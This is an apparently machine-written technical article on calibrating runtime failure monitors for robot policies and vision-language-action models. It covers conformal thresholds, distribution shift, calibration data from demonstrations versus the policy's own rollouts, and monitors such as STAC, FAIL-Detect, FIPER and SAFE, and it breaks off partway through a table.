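# Calibrating robot failure monitors for changed conditions, and whether simulation can replace real trials

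## How a failure monitor works and why its calibration data matter

A runtime failure monitor is a program that watches a robot and raises an alarm when the current attempt at a task looks likely to fail. The alarm gives the robot time to stop or back up, or a person time to take over, before the arm breaks something. The need for such monitors has grown with the spread of vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot controllers built on neural networks pretrained on large collections of images and text. A VLA receives camera pictures and a written instruction such as "close the drawer" and turns them into arm movements. It accepts instructions for tasks it was not trained on but fails at many of them. *SAFE* (2025), the paper behind a monitor of the same name, gives success rates as high as 80 to 90% on familiar tasks and 30 to 60% on new ones.

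The monitor raises an alarm when a running score crosses a threshold, which an engineer sets using recorded attempts. The error rates measured on those recordings carry over to later use only to the extent that later attempts resemble the recorded ones. Recording attempts on physical robots is slow, which makes simulated attempts an appealing substitute. Simulated attempts could be used either to train the monitor to recognise failures or to set the threshold, and a mismatch with reality causes different problems in each case.

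### One attempt, step by step

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, tested a Kinova robot arm on eight tabletop tasks, such as "put the mushroom on the plate". A learned controller, called the *policy*, moves the arm. On this robot, it takes in camera images, produces six small movements that together last 120 milliseconds, and then takes in new images. One complete attempt at a task is a *rollout*, which somebody afterwards labels a success or a failure. Of the 399 rollouts on the arm, 254 failed, more than half of them at the grasp. In one failed rollout of the mushroom task, for example, the gripper missed the mushroom and hit the table.

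The monitor runs alongside the policy. At every step t it computes a *failure score* s_t, which is higher when failure looks more likely and need not be a probability. In many recent monitors the score comes from a *probe*, a small neural network that reads the policy's activations (the numbers passed between the policy's layers). The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where s_t reaches the threshold h, and raises none if the score stays below h for the whole rollout.

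Suppose that in the mushroom rollout the score is 0.2 while the arm approaches, rises to 0.5 as the gripper drifts sideways, and reaches 0.8 once the gripper has missed. A threshold of 0.4 stops the arm before the miss. A threshold of 0.7 triggers the alarm too late to save the grasp, and a threshold of 0.9 never triggers it. The lowest threshold works best on this rollout, but it might needlessly interrupt another attempt in which the score rises to 0.5 and the mushroom would still have ended up on the plate.

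Whether an alarm is early depends on the *failure onset*, the moment when the decisive mistake becomes apparent or a human would take over. This moment can be hard to pinpoint. In the videos annotated for *SAFE*, some policies froze but might still have recovered, and others kept missing the same grasp until time ran out. The annotators marked the onset in these cases after a few seconds of standstill or a few retries.

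Over many rollouts, the *false-alarm rate* is the share of successful rollouts in which the alarm goes off at any step, and the *detection rate* is the share of failed rollouts in which it does. With a constant threshold, both rates depend on a single number per rollout. The alarm goes off exactly when the highest score of the rollout, M, reaches h, so the rest of the score's course can be ignored. (Some monitors let the threshold change as the rollout proceeds, on the same principle.)

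### Training the score, setting the threshold

Building a monitor uses recorded rollouts at two stages. In training, an optimiser adjusts the probe until labelled failures score high and labelled successes score low. In calibration, an engineer runs the finished probe over other rollouts and chooses the threshold h so that an error rate meets a target. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "calibration" often means the accuracy of stated probabilities.) The two sets of rollouts must be kept separate because a probe tends to fit its training rollouts too closely and score their successes lower than it would score new ones. A threshold based on those scores would be too low for new rollouts, and the alarm would go off too often.

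Training and calibration also need different data. A probe of this kind learns from both successes and failures, and the more varied the failures, the better. Calibrating for false alarms requires only successes. A probe trained on rollouts from the wrong conditions may separate successes from failures poorly in the conditions where it is used, and changing the threshold can't fix that. Even a good probe will get the wrong threshold if its calibration rollouts come from the wrong conditions.

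### The simplest conformal threshold

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that set cut-offs with a guaranteed error rate, whatever model produced the scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the general theory, and Podolinsky and colleagues describe the simplest version for robot alarms. The engineer picks a *target false-alarm rate* α, say 0.10, and proceeds as follows.

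1. Collect n successful rollouts that played no part in training.
2. Run the probe on each and keep only its highest score, which gives M₁ to Mₙ.
3. Sort these n numbers from lowest to highest.
4. Compute k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up, and set h to the k-th smallest number. If k is larger than n, set h to infinity.

With 19 successes and α = 0.10, k is 18, and the threshold is the second-highest of the nineteen scores.

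The proof is a matter of counting places. Take a new rollout that succeeds, and sort its highest score in among the n calibration scores. If the new rollout came about in the same way as the others, its score is equally likely to land in any of the n+1 places (leaving ties aside). It sets off the alarm only if it lands above the k-th smallest calibration score, and that leaves n+1−k places. Therefore

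P(false alarm) = (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

since k is at least (n+1)(1−α). For the nineteen successes this is two places out of twenty, exactly 10%. Rounding k up can only push the rate below the target, and by less than 1/(n+1).

The guarantee does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the probe. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that it would hold even if the scores were random noise, though the result would be useless. For example, an alarm based on noise and set to interrupt 10% of successes would also catch only about 10% of failures.

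The guarantee does not cover missed failures, because its derivation uses no failed rollouts. Bounding missed failures requires calibrating on failures. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this for driver warnings and robotic grasping in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*.

The clause "came about in the same way" is essential. Formally, it means that the calibration rollouts and the new one are *exchangeable*, so their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this condition, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. In practice, if someone shuffled the calibration recordings together with the later ones, nobody should be able to use the scores to tell them apart better than chance. The condition applies to whole rollouts. Steps within a rollout depend heavily on each other, but this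 does no harm because each rollout contributes only its highest score.

Many ordinary changes break exchangeability. Someone may move a camera, give the robot a task that had no calibration rollouts, or place objects a little farther from the gripper than they were in the calibration set. Retraining the policy also breaks it, because the probe then reads activations from a different network. *SAFE* acknowledges this problem for its own monitor, whose threshold is set on familiar tasks but applied to new ones.

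Even when the condition holds, the guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all rollouts. Suppose nine tenths of a robot's successful rollouts are on tasks where the alarm never misfires, and one tenth are on a task where it always does. The overall false-alarm rate is the guaranteed 10%, but the monitor is useless on that task.

### What thirteen rollouts can deliver

A finite threshold exists only if α is at least 1/(n+1), so a 5% false-alarm target requires at least 19 calibration successes, and a 1% target requires 99. With n = 13 and α = 0.05, for example, (n+1)(1−α) is 13.3, which rounds up to k = 14, but there are only 13 scores. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the monitor keeps false alarms under 5% by never raising an alarm. With α = 0.10, the product is 12.6, so k is 13 and the threshold is the highest calibration score.

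Thirteen calibration successes is a realistic number. Podolinsky and colleagues had 12 to 14 on the physical arm after 399 rollouts, most of which failed. They also held out one task in each run to test the monitor on something new, and used most of the remaining data to train and check the probe. With so few successes for calibration, their real-robot curves start at a false-alarm rate of about 8%. The same limit applies to missed failures. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) gives 1/(N+1) as the smallest miss rate that can be enforced with N unsafe recordings.

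The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. The threshold from that set has a true false-alarm rate, meaning the rate over endless further rollouts, which may be above or below α. Angelopoulos and colleagues show exactly how this rate varies across calibration sets if the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution (exchangeability alone is too weak here) and the scores have no ties. In terms of false alarms, the true rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters n+1−k and k. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, its mean is α and its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2).

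With thirteen successes and α = 0.10, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 1/14, or about 7%. Half of all such calibration sets give a rate below about 5%, but one in four gives a rate above the 10% target, and about one in eighteen gives a rate above 20%. To be 90% sure that the true rate is no higher than 10%, an engineer needs at least 22 successes, even with the threshold set at their highest score. At a 10% target, the standard deviation of the true rate is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 successes, 3 points with 99 and just under 1 point with 999. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about a thousand calibration examples as a rule of thumb, which typically keeps the true rate between 8 and 12%.

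A short trial run also doesn't reveal which kind of calibration set one has drawn. If the true false-alarm rate is 10%, thirteen more successful rollouts will produce no false alarms about a quarter of the time, and three or more about 13% of the time. Small real-robot experiments can therefore provide only a rough check of a promised false-alarm rate.

### What a shift does, and what recalibration repairs

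A hypothetical example separates the two kinds of damage. Suppose the highest score in a successful rollout follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the highest score in a failed rollout follows one with mean 3 and the same variance, and the calibration set is large enough that sampling error is negligible. For α = 0.10, the threshold is then 1.28, which 10% of successes exceed, and the alarm catches 96% of failures.

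Now suppose the robot moves to a new kitchen. The policy still succeeds at times, but the unfamiliar surroundings raise the scores of successful rollouts by 1, while failures stay centred on 3. With the old threshold, the false alarm rate rises from 10% to 39%. Recalibrating on successes from the new kitchen moves the threshold to 2.28 and brings the rate back to 10%. At this higher threshold, the monitor catches only 76% of failures, because the scores of successes and failures are closer together than before. Recalibration cannot restore that separation, which requires a score that better distinguishes failures from successes.

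| Situation | Threshold | False alarms | Failures caught | ROC-AUC | Balanced accuracy | F1, half of rollouts fail | F1, one in ten fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment matches calibration | 1.28 | 10% | 96% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Successes shift to 1, old threshold | 1.28 | 39% | 96% | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| Successes shift to 1, new threshold | 2.28 | 10% | 76% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

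How much recalibration recovers depends on whether the failures' scores shift too. If they had also risen by 1, the new threshold would have restored both original rates. A downward shift is harder to notice. If the scores of successes and failures both fall by 1 and the threshold stays at 1.28, false alarms drop to about 1%, but the share of failures caught also drops, from 96% to 76%. An engineer who checks only that false alarms stay within the promised 10% will miss the problem. Lowering the threshold to 0.28 would restore both rates.

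The last four columns of the table hold the metrics in which papers on failure detection usually state their results. *ROC-AUC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It involves no threshold, so it stays at 0.92 with or without recalibration and cannot show whether an alarm meets its promised rate. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the detection rate and the share of successes that raise no alarm. It depends on the threshold, but it weights missed failures and false alarms equally, which few robot owners would do. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of alarms that were justified. It also varies with how often the robot fails. If half of all rollouts fail, the old and new thresholds in the shifted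 kitchen both give an F1 of 0.82, although one interrupts four times as many successes as the other. If only one rollout in ten fails, their F1 scores differ clearly.

A monitor with a high ROC-AUC can also produce an unusable alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) trained a probe on a VLA in simulation while a black rectangle hid part of the camera image. Within failed rollouts, the probe separated the steps just before the failure from other steps with an ROC-AUC of 0.972, helped by fitting and testing on the same tasks and starting positions. Mahato and Ren then set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores on rollouts with clean images. Warnings were active on fewer than 3% of the steps in clean rollouts, but because each rollout has many steps, this still amounted to an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout.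 The policy succeeded in only 57 of 100 clean rollouts in the main experiment, so some of these warnings may have been justified. They describe their percentile as a calibration rule and disclaim any safety guarantee.

Rollout length can also distort comparisons. In the simulator behind one of *SAFE*'s benchmarks, a successful rollout ends as soon as the robot finishes the task, while a failed one runs until the time limit. A monitor that only counted elapsed steps would separate the two perfectly. The evaluation therefore cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of that task's shortest rollout.

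### Why real calibration rollouts are scarce

Collecting even a few dozen successes on a physical robot requires a person's time throughout. In the *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) benchmark, an operator resets the scene and randomizes the object positions before each rollout, decides when to stop the robot, and scores the attempt by hand. The benchmark aimed for 30 rollouts per task-policy pair. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) gives 20 to 30 real trials as typical when researchers compare manipulation policies, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) gives a range of 10 to 60. If half of 20 to 30 trials succeed, the resulting 10 to 15 successes allow a finite threshold only for a target false-alarm rate of at least about 6 to 9%. Setting aside some of those successes for training would raise that minimum.

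*R2S-Eval* (2026) found that the time operators spent running, resetting, supervising and recording trials grew roughly in proportion to the number of trials, so larger programmes do not reduce the work per trial. Sharing the work among several laboratories allows more trials, but *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) reports that each one still takes as much effort. Automation can remove some of this work. In *ScaleEvals* (2026), the robot keeps handling the same objects without resets, acrylic barriers keep the objects within reach, and a chat message calls an operator when the hardware has a fault. But a robot that starts each attempt wherever the last one ended starts from different scenes than a robot in a tidy workplace, which matters for calibration.

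Existing archives are little help. The large public robot datasets consist mostly of demonstrations, in which a person steers the arm. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) reports that none of eight representative real-world benchmarks released its rollouts as a labelled collection. Even a large archive of labelled rollouts would help only with the policies that produced it, because a probe needs activations from the policy it will monitor.

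Failed rollouts are also risky, because an arm that hits the table can damage itself or hurt somebody. Labelling used to be a heavy burden too, and deciding when a failure began still takes judgement, but labelling is now much cheaper. Podolinsky and colleagues had a commercial AI model label their videos for about one cent per failed rollout. Robot time and the person who resets the scene are still expensive.

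In simulation, a program resets the scene and checks for success, many copies run at once, and nothing breaks. The case for simulation is strongest in training, which needs many failures. For setting the threshold, a few dozen real successes may be more useful than any number of simulated ones. If the original scores in the kitchen example stand for a simulator and the shifted ones for the real robot, a thousand simulated successes set the threshold very precisely, but at a value that produces 39% false alarms on the real robot. Setting the threshold at the highest score from thirteen real successes produces 7% false alarms on average, and more than 20% about one time in eighteen. However, a threshold that high typically catches only about 65% of failures, compared with 76% for a threshold based on a large matched set.

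## Demonstrations versus the policy's own runs as calibration data

An engineer who is short of calibration rollouts may be able to use the policy's training demonstrations instead, which would take less effort than simulation. Many robot policies learn by imitating recordings of a person steering the arm through the task dozens or hundreds of times. These recordings exist before anyone starts on a monitor, and nearly all of them show successes, which are all that calibrating for false alarms requires. If the demonstrations could set the threshold, the monitor would need no extra robot time.

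In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), Agia, Sinha and colleagues tried calibrating their monitor, Sentinel, on demonstrations, but went back to recording the policy's own rollouts. Later systems still used only successful rollouts to set the threshold, but changed most of the rest of Sentinel's design.

### Scoring the disagreement between plans

Sentinel's main score is STAC, or statistical temporal action consistency. It relies on many policies planning further ahead than they act. In one test task, the policy plans the next 16 steps, carries out the first 8, and then plans again from new camera images. The second half of the old plan and the first half of the new one cover the same 8 steps. The two usually agree in familiar conditions, but they often conflict when the arm is about to jitter or collide.

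Two single plans can also differ harmlessly, because a policy that has learned to pass an obstacle on either side picks a side at random. STAC therefore draws a whole batch of plans each time (256 in the most variable tasks, 32 in others) and measures a statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one over the shared steps. D is close to zero when both batches come from the same distribution. After j comparisons the score is the running total

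η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D_j.

The total never falls, so a rollout's highest total is its final one. Agia and colleagues set a constant threshold at the 95th percentile of these final totals, using 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task and 10 for the one physical task.

In one simulated task, two mobile arms fold down the lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts with boxes of familiar size and 41% with rescaled boxes. STAC raised false alarms on 6% of the familiar successes and 7% of the successes with rescaled boxes, and it caught 99% of the failures. The conformal guarantee did not cover the rescaled boxes, since the calibration set contained none. Three other monitors, calibrated on the same rollouts, scored how far the robot's observations differed from those in the calibration set. Their false-alarm rates were 5% or less on familiar boxes and 100% on rescaled ones. Rescaling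 a box always changes the image, but it disrupts the policy's plans mainly when the policy can't handle the new size.

On the physical robot, which pushes a chair under a table, STAC caught eight of ten failures and interrupted one of ten successes. The lowest false-alarm rate that ten calibration scores can guarantee is about 9%, above the 5% target. One false alarm in ten successes is also compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%.

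STAC misses failures in which the robot's plans are consistent with each other but wrong. In a simulated task where the robots had to cover a box with a blanket, unfamiliar starting positions led the policy to consistently put the blanket in the wrong place, and STAC caught only 12% of the failures. Sentinel therefore also uses a general-purpose vision-language model to check video of the attempt for progress. Together, the two detectors caught 88% of these failures and raised false alarms on 11% of successful attempts.

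### Why demonstrations set the threshold too low

STAC can score a demonstration if the policy plans from the recorded images without moving the arm. Agia and colleagues report that false alarms rose significantly when they set the threshold on demonstrations, but they give no figure. Agia's doctoral dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), repeats the finding and the explanation that the monitor flagged successful rollouts as failures because the policy had drifted into situations its demonstrators never visited.

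The drift starts with a small error, such as the policy placing the gripper a few millimetres off. The next camera image then differs slightly from any in the demonstrations, which makes the next prediction a little worse, and the errors compound. A policy that errs at one step in a thousand in situations from the demonstrations makes 0.1 errors on average over 100 such steps. If, in the worst case, it never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong too, the average rises to about 5. Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples that number, which is why researchers describe the error as growing quadratically with task length.

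Successful rollouts drift less than this worst case, but they still drift, and their plans disagree more than plans made from a demonstrator's images. A threshold that only 5% of demonstrations exceed is therefore too low for the policy's own successes. Demonstrations and rollouts are not exchangeable, even if the robot, the room and the task are the same. The policy was also trained on the demonstrations, which probably makes its plans on them even more consistent.

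This is a single experiment with one kind of score, and without knowing its size, we can't tell whether a correction might have made the demonstrations usable for calibration. But the mechanism is general and should affect any score that rises as the policy moves away from its training data, which includes most scores in this field.

### Which successes to keep

Agia and colleagues also advise against calibrating on every successful rollout. A policy may close the box but damage the lids. Including that rollout in the calibration set raises the threshold, so the monitor may not flag similar damage later. For their simulated tasks, they manually removed successes with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter.

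Removing some successful rollouts from the calibration data makes the alarm more sensitive, but its error rate then applies only to the kind of successes that remain. Suppose one in ten successes is jittery, the engineer removes all of these, and the alarm later goes off on every one like them. With a 5% target on the clean successes, the monitor interrupts 14.5% of all rollouts that would have completed the task. That is fine if the owner wants jittery rollouts stopped, but the evaluation must then also label them as failures.

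Calibrating on successes alone has become common practice, sometimes with the minimum number of rollouts the target allows. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 per task for a 5% target. Rollouts also go out of date. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior among the reasons a guarantee may no longer hold after deployment.

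### A threshold that follows the task

Demonstrations can still be used to train the failure score. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built a monitor called FAIL-Detect in two stages. In the first, a network learns from the demonstrations alone what a successful attempt looks like. Their most consistent score, logpZO, comes from a network trained to turn the policy's observations into random noise. Unfamiliar observations tend to become longer noise vectors than familiar ones, so the squared length can serve as the failure score. The second stage sets the threshold using the policy's own successful rollouts. The policy's usual drift raises the scores of these rollouts too, so the threshold allows for it.

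FAIL-Detect's threshold changes over time, because a score that is normal during a delicate grasp may indicate a problem while the arm moves through free space. FAIL-Detect uses functional conformal prediction to set this upper limit, μ_t + h_t.

1. Split the successful calibration rollouts into groups A and B.
2. From group A, compute the mean score μ_t at each step and a spread s_t, which is larger where scores vary more.
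3. For each rollout in group B, find its largest scaled rise above the mean, R = max over t of (score_t − μ_t)/s_t.
4. Sort the values of R and take the k-th smallest, q, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ as before and n the size of group B.
5. Set h_t = q·s_t.

*Foresight* (2026) writes the difference in step 3 in this order. The FAIL-Detect appendix reverses it, which would measure how far scores fall below the mean.

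This made-up example has three steps, three rollouts in group A, four in group B, and α = 0.20. The spread is the largest distance from the mean in group A, which is one of the options in FAIL-Detect.

| | Approach | Grasp | Place | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | |
| A2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 | |
| A3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| Mean μ_t | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | |
| Spread s_t | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
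| B1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| B3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| B4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| Threshold μ_t + h_t | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 | |

With four values of R, k is 4, so q is the highest value, 1.5. The counting argument for the constant threshold still applies, because the mean and spread were calculated beforehand from group A and each rollout in group B contributes a single number. A new successful rollout under the same conditions has a one-in-five chance of an R above q. A constant threshold with the same target would be 0.90 throughout, so if the robot drops the object while placing it and the score rises to 0.60, only the band raises an alarm.

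The rounding in step 4 matters because there are so few rollouts. An ordinary interpolated 80th percentile of the four values is 1.2, which puts the false-alarm rate between 20% and 40%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) builds its band from an uncorrected percentile and describes the resulting error level as approximate.

### When the robot slows down

The band compares the third step of a new rollout with the third step of the calibration rollouts. If an unfamiliar object slows the arm, the arm may still be grasping at the third step. A score of 0.60 is normal for a grasp, but the threshold has already dropped to 0.35, so the alarm stops an attempt that was going well. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a constant threshold for this reason. *ReAP* (2026) considers lining rollouts up by elapsed time, by normalized time or by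 stage of the task. Normalizing by a rollout's own length requires a live monitor to predict when the attempt will end, and using stages requires recognising them. A constant threshold doesn't prevent these false alarms if the score is a running total like STAC's, because a slower success adds up more terms.

Xu and colleagues tested their thresholds under several shifts. In four simulated tasks, they moved the camera up by 10 cm partway through the rollout, which cut the policy's success rate on one task from 90% to 63%. Thresholds calibrated on successes in familiar conditions, 747 to 989 per task for the main policies, still worked well. On a physical two-armed robot, they calibrated on 23 or 30 such successes and then changed the scene. In the folding task they crumpled the towel and added a stray spatula, and in the cleaning task they replaced the usual white or grey towel with a green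 one. Most scores did worse after these changes, and some flagged every successful rollout. They observe that successes in the altered scenes were often slow or jittery, and suggest that some should perhaps have counted as failures. That may be right, but relabelling successes because the monitor flagged them would make the evaluation unable to measure false alarms.

Calibrating separately on successes from the altered scene helped, but it took 14 to 17 successes per scene. With the green towel, the policy succeeded in 40% of 50 test rollouts, so collecting 14 successes would take about 35 attempts. Only 10 of those 14 set the width of the band, so the lowest false-alarm rate they can guarantee is again about 9%. The difference from the simulation results may come partly from the hardware, but the experiment can't show how much, because a raised camera and a crumpled towel are different changes.

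Averaged over the tasks, the best score in each setting reached a balanced accuracy of about 75% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These averages somewhat overstate how well the method would perform in practice, because an engineer has to choose a score before seeing the test results.

The same simulated tests included STAC, without Sentinel's video check. It ranked among the three best methods in 6 of 16 comparisons, against 12 for logpZO, and its alarms usually came after an average successful run would have finished. STAC took 1.45 seconds to compute per planning step, against 0.04 or less for logpZO, so Xu and colleagues left it out of the hardware tests. Replacing STAC's constant threshold with a time-varying band made the alarms earlier in all eight settings, but accuracy improved in only five and fell in the other three. In a task where the arm places a square nut on a peg, the average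 alarm moved from step 352 to step 119, and a success took 151 steps on average.

*FailureSpot* (2026), which sets its band on successful rollouts as SAFE does, describes a real-time variant of STAC that compares single plans. This saves computation but may cause more false alarms. When Agia and colleagues replaced the comparison of whole batches with a simpler minimum distance, false alarms on the rescaled boxes rose to 73%.

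### Requiring two warning signs

A monitor that measures unfamiliarity will raise an alarm over harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) reduced such alarms with FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's planned actions are also uncertain.

To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER uses two networks that take the policy's internal encoding of the camera images as input. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful rollouts to copy the first one's outputs. Their outputs tend to differ more on unfamiliar inputs, and the size of the difference is the score.

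To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of plans, divides the space around the gripper into cells and computes the entropy of the planned positions at each future step. The entropy is 1 bit if 16 of 32 plans fall in one cell at the left block and the other 16 in one cell at the right block, and 3 bits if the plans scatter evenly over eight cells. Once the policy commits to the right block, all 32 plans fall in one cell and the entropy drops to zero. At that moment, STAC measures a large disagreement between the old batch and the new one, although nothing has gone wrong.

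The monitor sums both scores over a sliding window of recent steps, so a single odd image has little effect. A block of a new size may push the first score over its threshold, but the alarm stays off as long as the policy's plans remain concentrated. If each threshold meets the target false-alarm rate, the combined alarm does too, because it can't go off more often than either score crosses its threshold.

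Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 successes for each of three simulated tasks and 10 for each of two physical ones. The tests changed block sizes and target positions, the shape of an object the robot had to push, the starting position and twist of a rope, and the starting position of a chair. The simulated tests had 300 to 800 rollouts per task, some of them in familiar scenes, while the physical tests had only 20 per task. The table gives averages over the five tasks and over target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%.

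| Alarm requires | Type of threshold | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Conformal band | 72% | 16% |
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 13% |
| Both signals | Separate limit at each step | 91% | 35% |
| Either signal | Conformal band | 98% | 82% |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 57% |
| Either signal | Separate limit at each step | 100% | 95% |

Requiring both signals greatly reduces false alarms under every type of threshold. The main results use the threshold in the third row, which interrupts about a third of successful rollouts. This threshold controls the error at each step separately, so false alarms add up over a rollout, as they did with Mahato and Ren's threshold. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover this type of threshold. The conformal band and the constant threshold also exceed their target false-alarm rates,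 but for these two the altered scenes are enough to void the guarantee.

FIPER also trains its unfamiliarity network on the same rollouts that set the thresholds. Römer and colleagues note that the guarantee strictly requires separate sets, but report that sharing worked well in their experiments. Sharing is tempting with only ten successes on a physical robot, but it tends to set the threshold too low. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its results across the test tasks, so the comparison used failures even though the monitor's training and calibration didn't.

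On average, FIPER reached a balanced accuracy of 78%, against 69% for logpZO and 68% for STAC. Each method was tested with the window that worked best for it, so STAC did not use its original running total. In a separate comparison, Römer and colleagues found that running totals often improve accuracy but delay the alarm, mostly because they distinguish failed rollouts by their greater length. The evaluation method can affect reported accuracy as much as the choice of score. On a task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, Agia and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy above 90% for STAC. Römer and colleagues got 71% on the same released rollouts, using a sliding window and averaging over ten target rates.

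## SAFE: one monitor for many tasks, calibrated on familiar ones

Sentinel, FAIL-Detect and FIPER need successful calibration rollouts from each task they monitor. That is practical for a robot that folds towels all day, but not for a VLA, whose main attraction is that its owner can type in a new instruction and have the robot try it at once. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a single probe on several "seen" tasks and set its threshold with further rollouts of those tasks. They then used the probe and threshold on "unseen" tasks, which had supplied no rollouts for either step.

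### A common region for failures

A single monitor can work across tasks only if failures at different tasks look alike somewhere in the policy's activations. Gu and colleagues looked for this in π0-FAST, a VLA that they ran on simulated tabletop tasks. They recorded the last-layer activations at every step and mapped them with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours together. Activations from failed rollouts of different tasks clustered in one region, and those from successful rollouts stayed outside it. In one rollout, the points moved into this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot. t-SNE had no access to the success labels, so the separation can't come from fitting them.

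Gu and colleagues conclude that VLAs have general, high-level knowledge of success and failure, but the same map could simply reflect one common kind of failure. In that simulator, π0-FAST failed mostly because its actions became unstable and the arm swung into odd positions outside the camera's view. Images without the arm look much alike whatever the task, and the activations probably do too. A probe that detects this pattern is useful, but it may not have learned to detect failure in general.

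The maps for other policies support the same conclusion. The VLA OpenVLA usually failed by freezing or shaking in place, and its failed steps formed many small clusters with no common region. On a real arm, the map barely separated successes from failures. Gu and colleagues suggest this is because the real tasks were more varied, so failure meant different things in different tasks. But a flat map can miss differences that a trained network finds, and SAFE still ranked OpenVLA's rollouts fairly well on unseen tasks.

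### Two probes

SAFE comes in two versions. Both read last-layer activations and add less than a millisecond per step.

SAFE-MLP uses a multilayer perceptron, a small network that looks at each step on its own. It turns the activations at step t into a number p_t between 0 and 1, and the failure score is the running total

s_t = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_t,

which can never exceed t. During training, each step of a successful rollout adds s_t to the loss, and each step of a failed one adds t − s_t. The optimiser therefore pushes every p_t towards 0 in successes and towards 1 in failures.

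SAFE-LSTM uses a long short-term memory network, which carries information from step to step, so its score can depend on the whole rollout so far. The network outputs s_t directly, as a number between 0 and 1. Its loss is the standard cross-entropy, which is −log s_t at each step of a failed rollout and −log(1 − s_t) at each step of a successful one. For both probes, Gu and colleagues weighted the losses so that the rarer outcome counts as much as the common one.

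Neither loss accounts for when the failure happened. If the robot grasps a carrot properly, carries it across the table and drops it beside the bowl, even the good grasp is treated as part of a failure. The same grasp in another rollout counts as part of a success. If such grasps are equally common in both groups, cross-entropy is lowest at a score of 0.5, which is a reasonable way to express ignorance. The MLP's loss is linear in p_t, so every score from 0 to 1 gives the same total loss for these grasps, and an extreme score becomes optimal as soon as they are slightly more common in one group. Labelling whole rollouts saves a lot of work and tends to make a probe respond to early signs of trouble, but also to anything else that goes along with failure, such as a difficult task.

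Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, kept the whole-rollout labels but dropped the assumption that every step of a failed rollout looks like a failure. Their main loss requires only that the highest step score in a failed rollout exceed the highest in a successful one. A second loss pushes up the scores after the sharpest rise in a failed rollout relative to those before it. When they trained the same network with uniform labels instead, balanced accuracy fell by 19.4 percentage points on OpenVLA's rollouts and 18.6 on those of π0, another VLA.

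Those figures overstate the harm to SAFE-MLP. In the same experiments, its balanced accuracy, averaged over seen and unseen tasks, was about 80% with OpenVLA and 84% with π0. Hide-and-Seek reached 84% and 89%, and the LSTM with uniform labels reached 65% and 70%. SAFE-LSTM did about as badly as that LSTM, at 68% and 69%. Uniform labels seem to hurt a probe with memory much more than one that adds up separate scores, though two policies on one benchmark are weak evidence for a general rule.

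A probe may not need failed rollouts for training. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor trained only on successful demonstrations. It estimates task progress from the activations and raises an alarm when that progress differs from what is expected. Its ROC-AUC was 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones, matching or exceeding SAFE's in the same tests.

### Which tasks were held out

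Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on two simulated benchmarks and a real robot. The first benchmark, LIBERO-10, has ten tabletop tasks with varied objects and scenes. The second, SimplerEnv, imitates the scenes in two collections of real robot recordings, each from a different robot, so that policies trained on real recordings can run in it. The real robot, a Franka arm, attempted thirteen tasks, including closing a drawer, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth.

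| Setting | Policy | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Rollouts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, each with its own probe | 7 | 3 | 50 |
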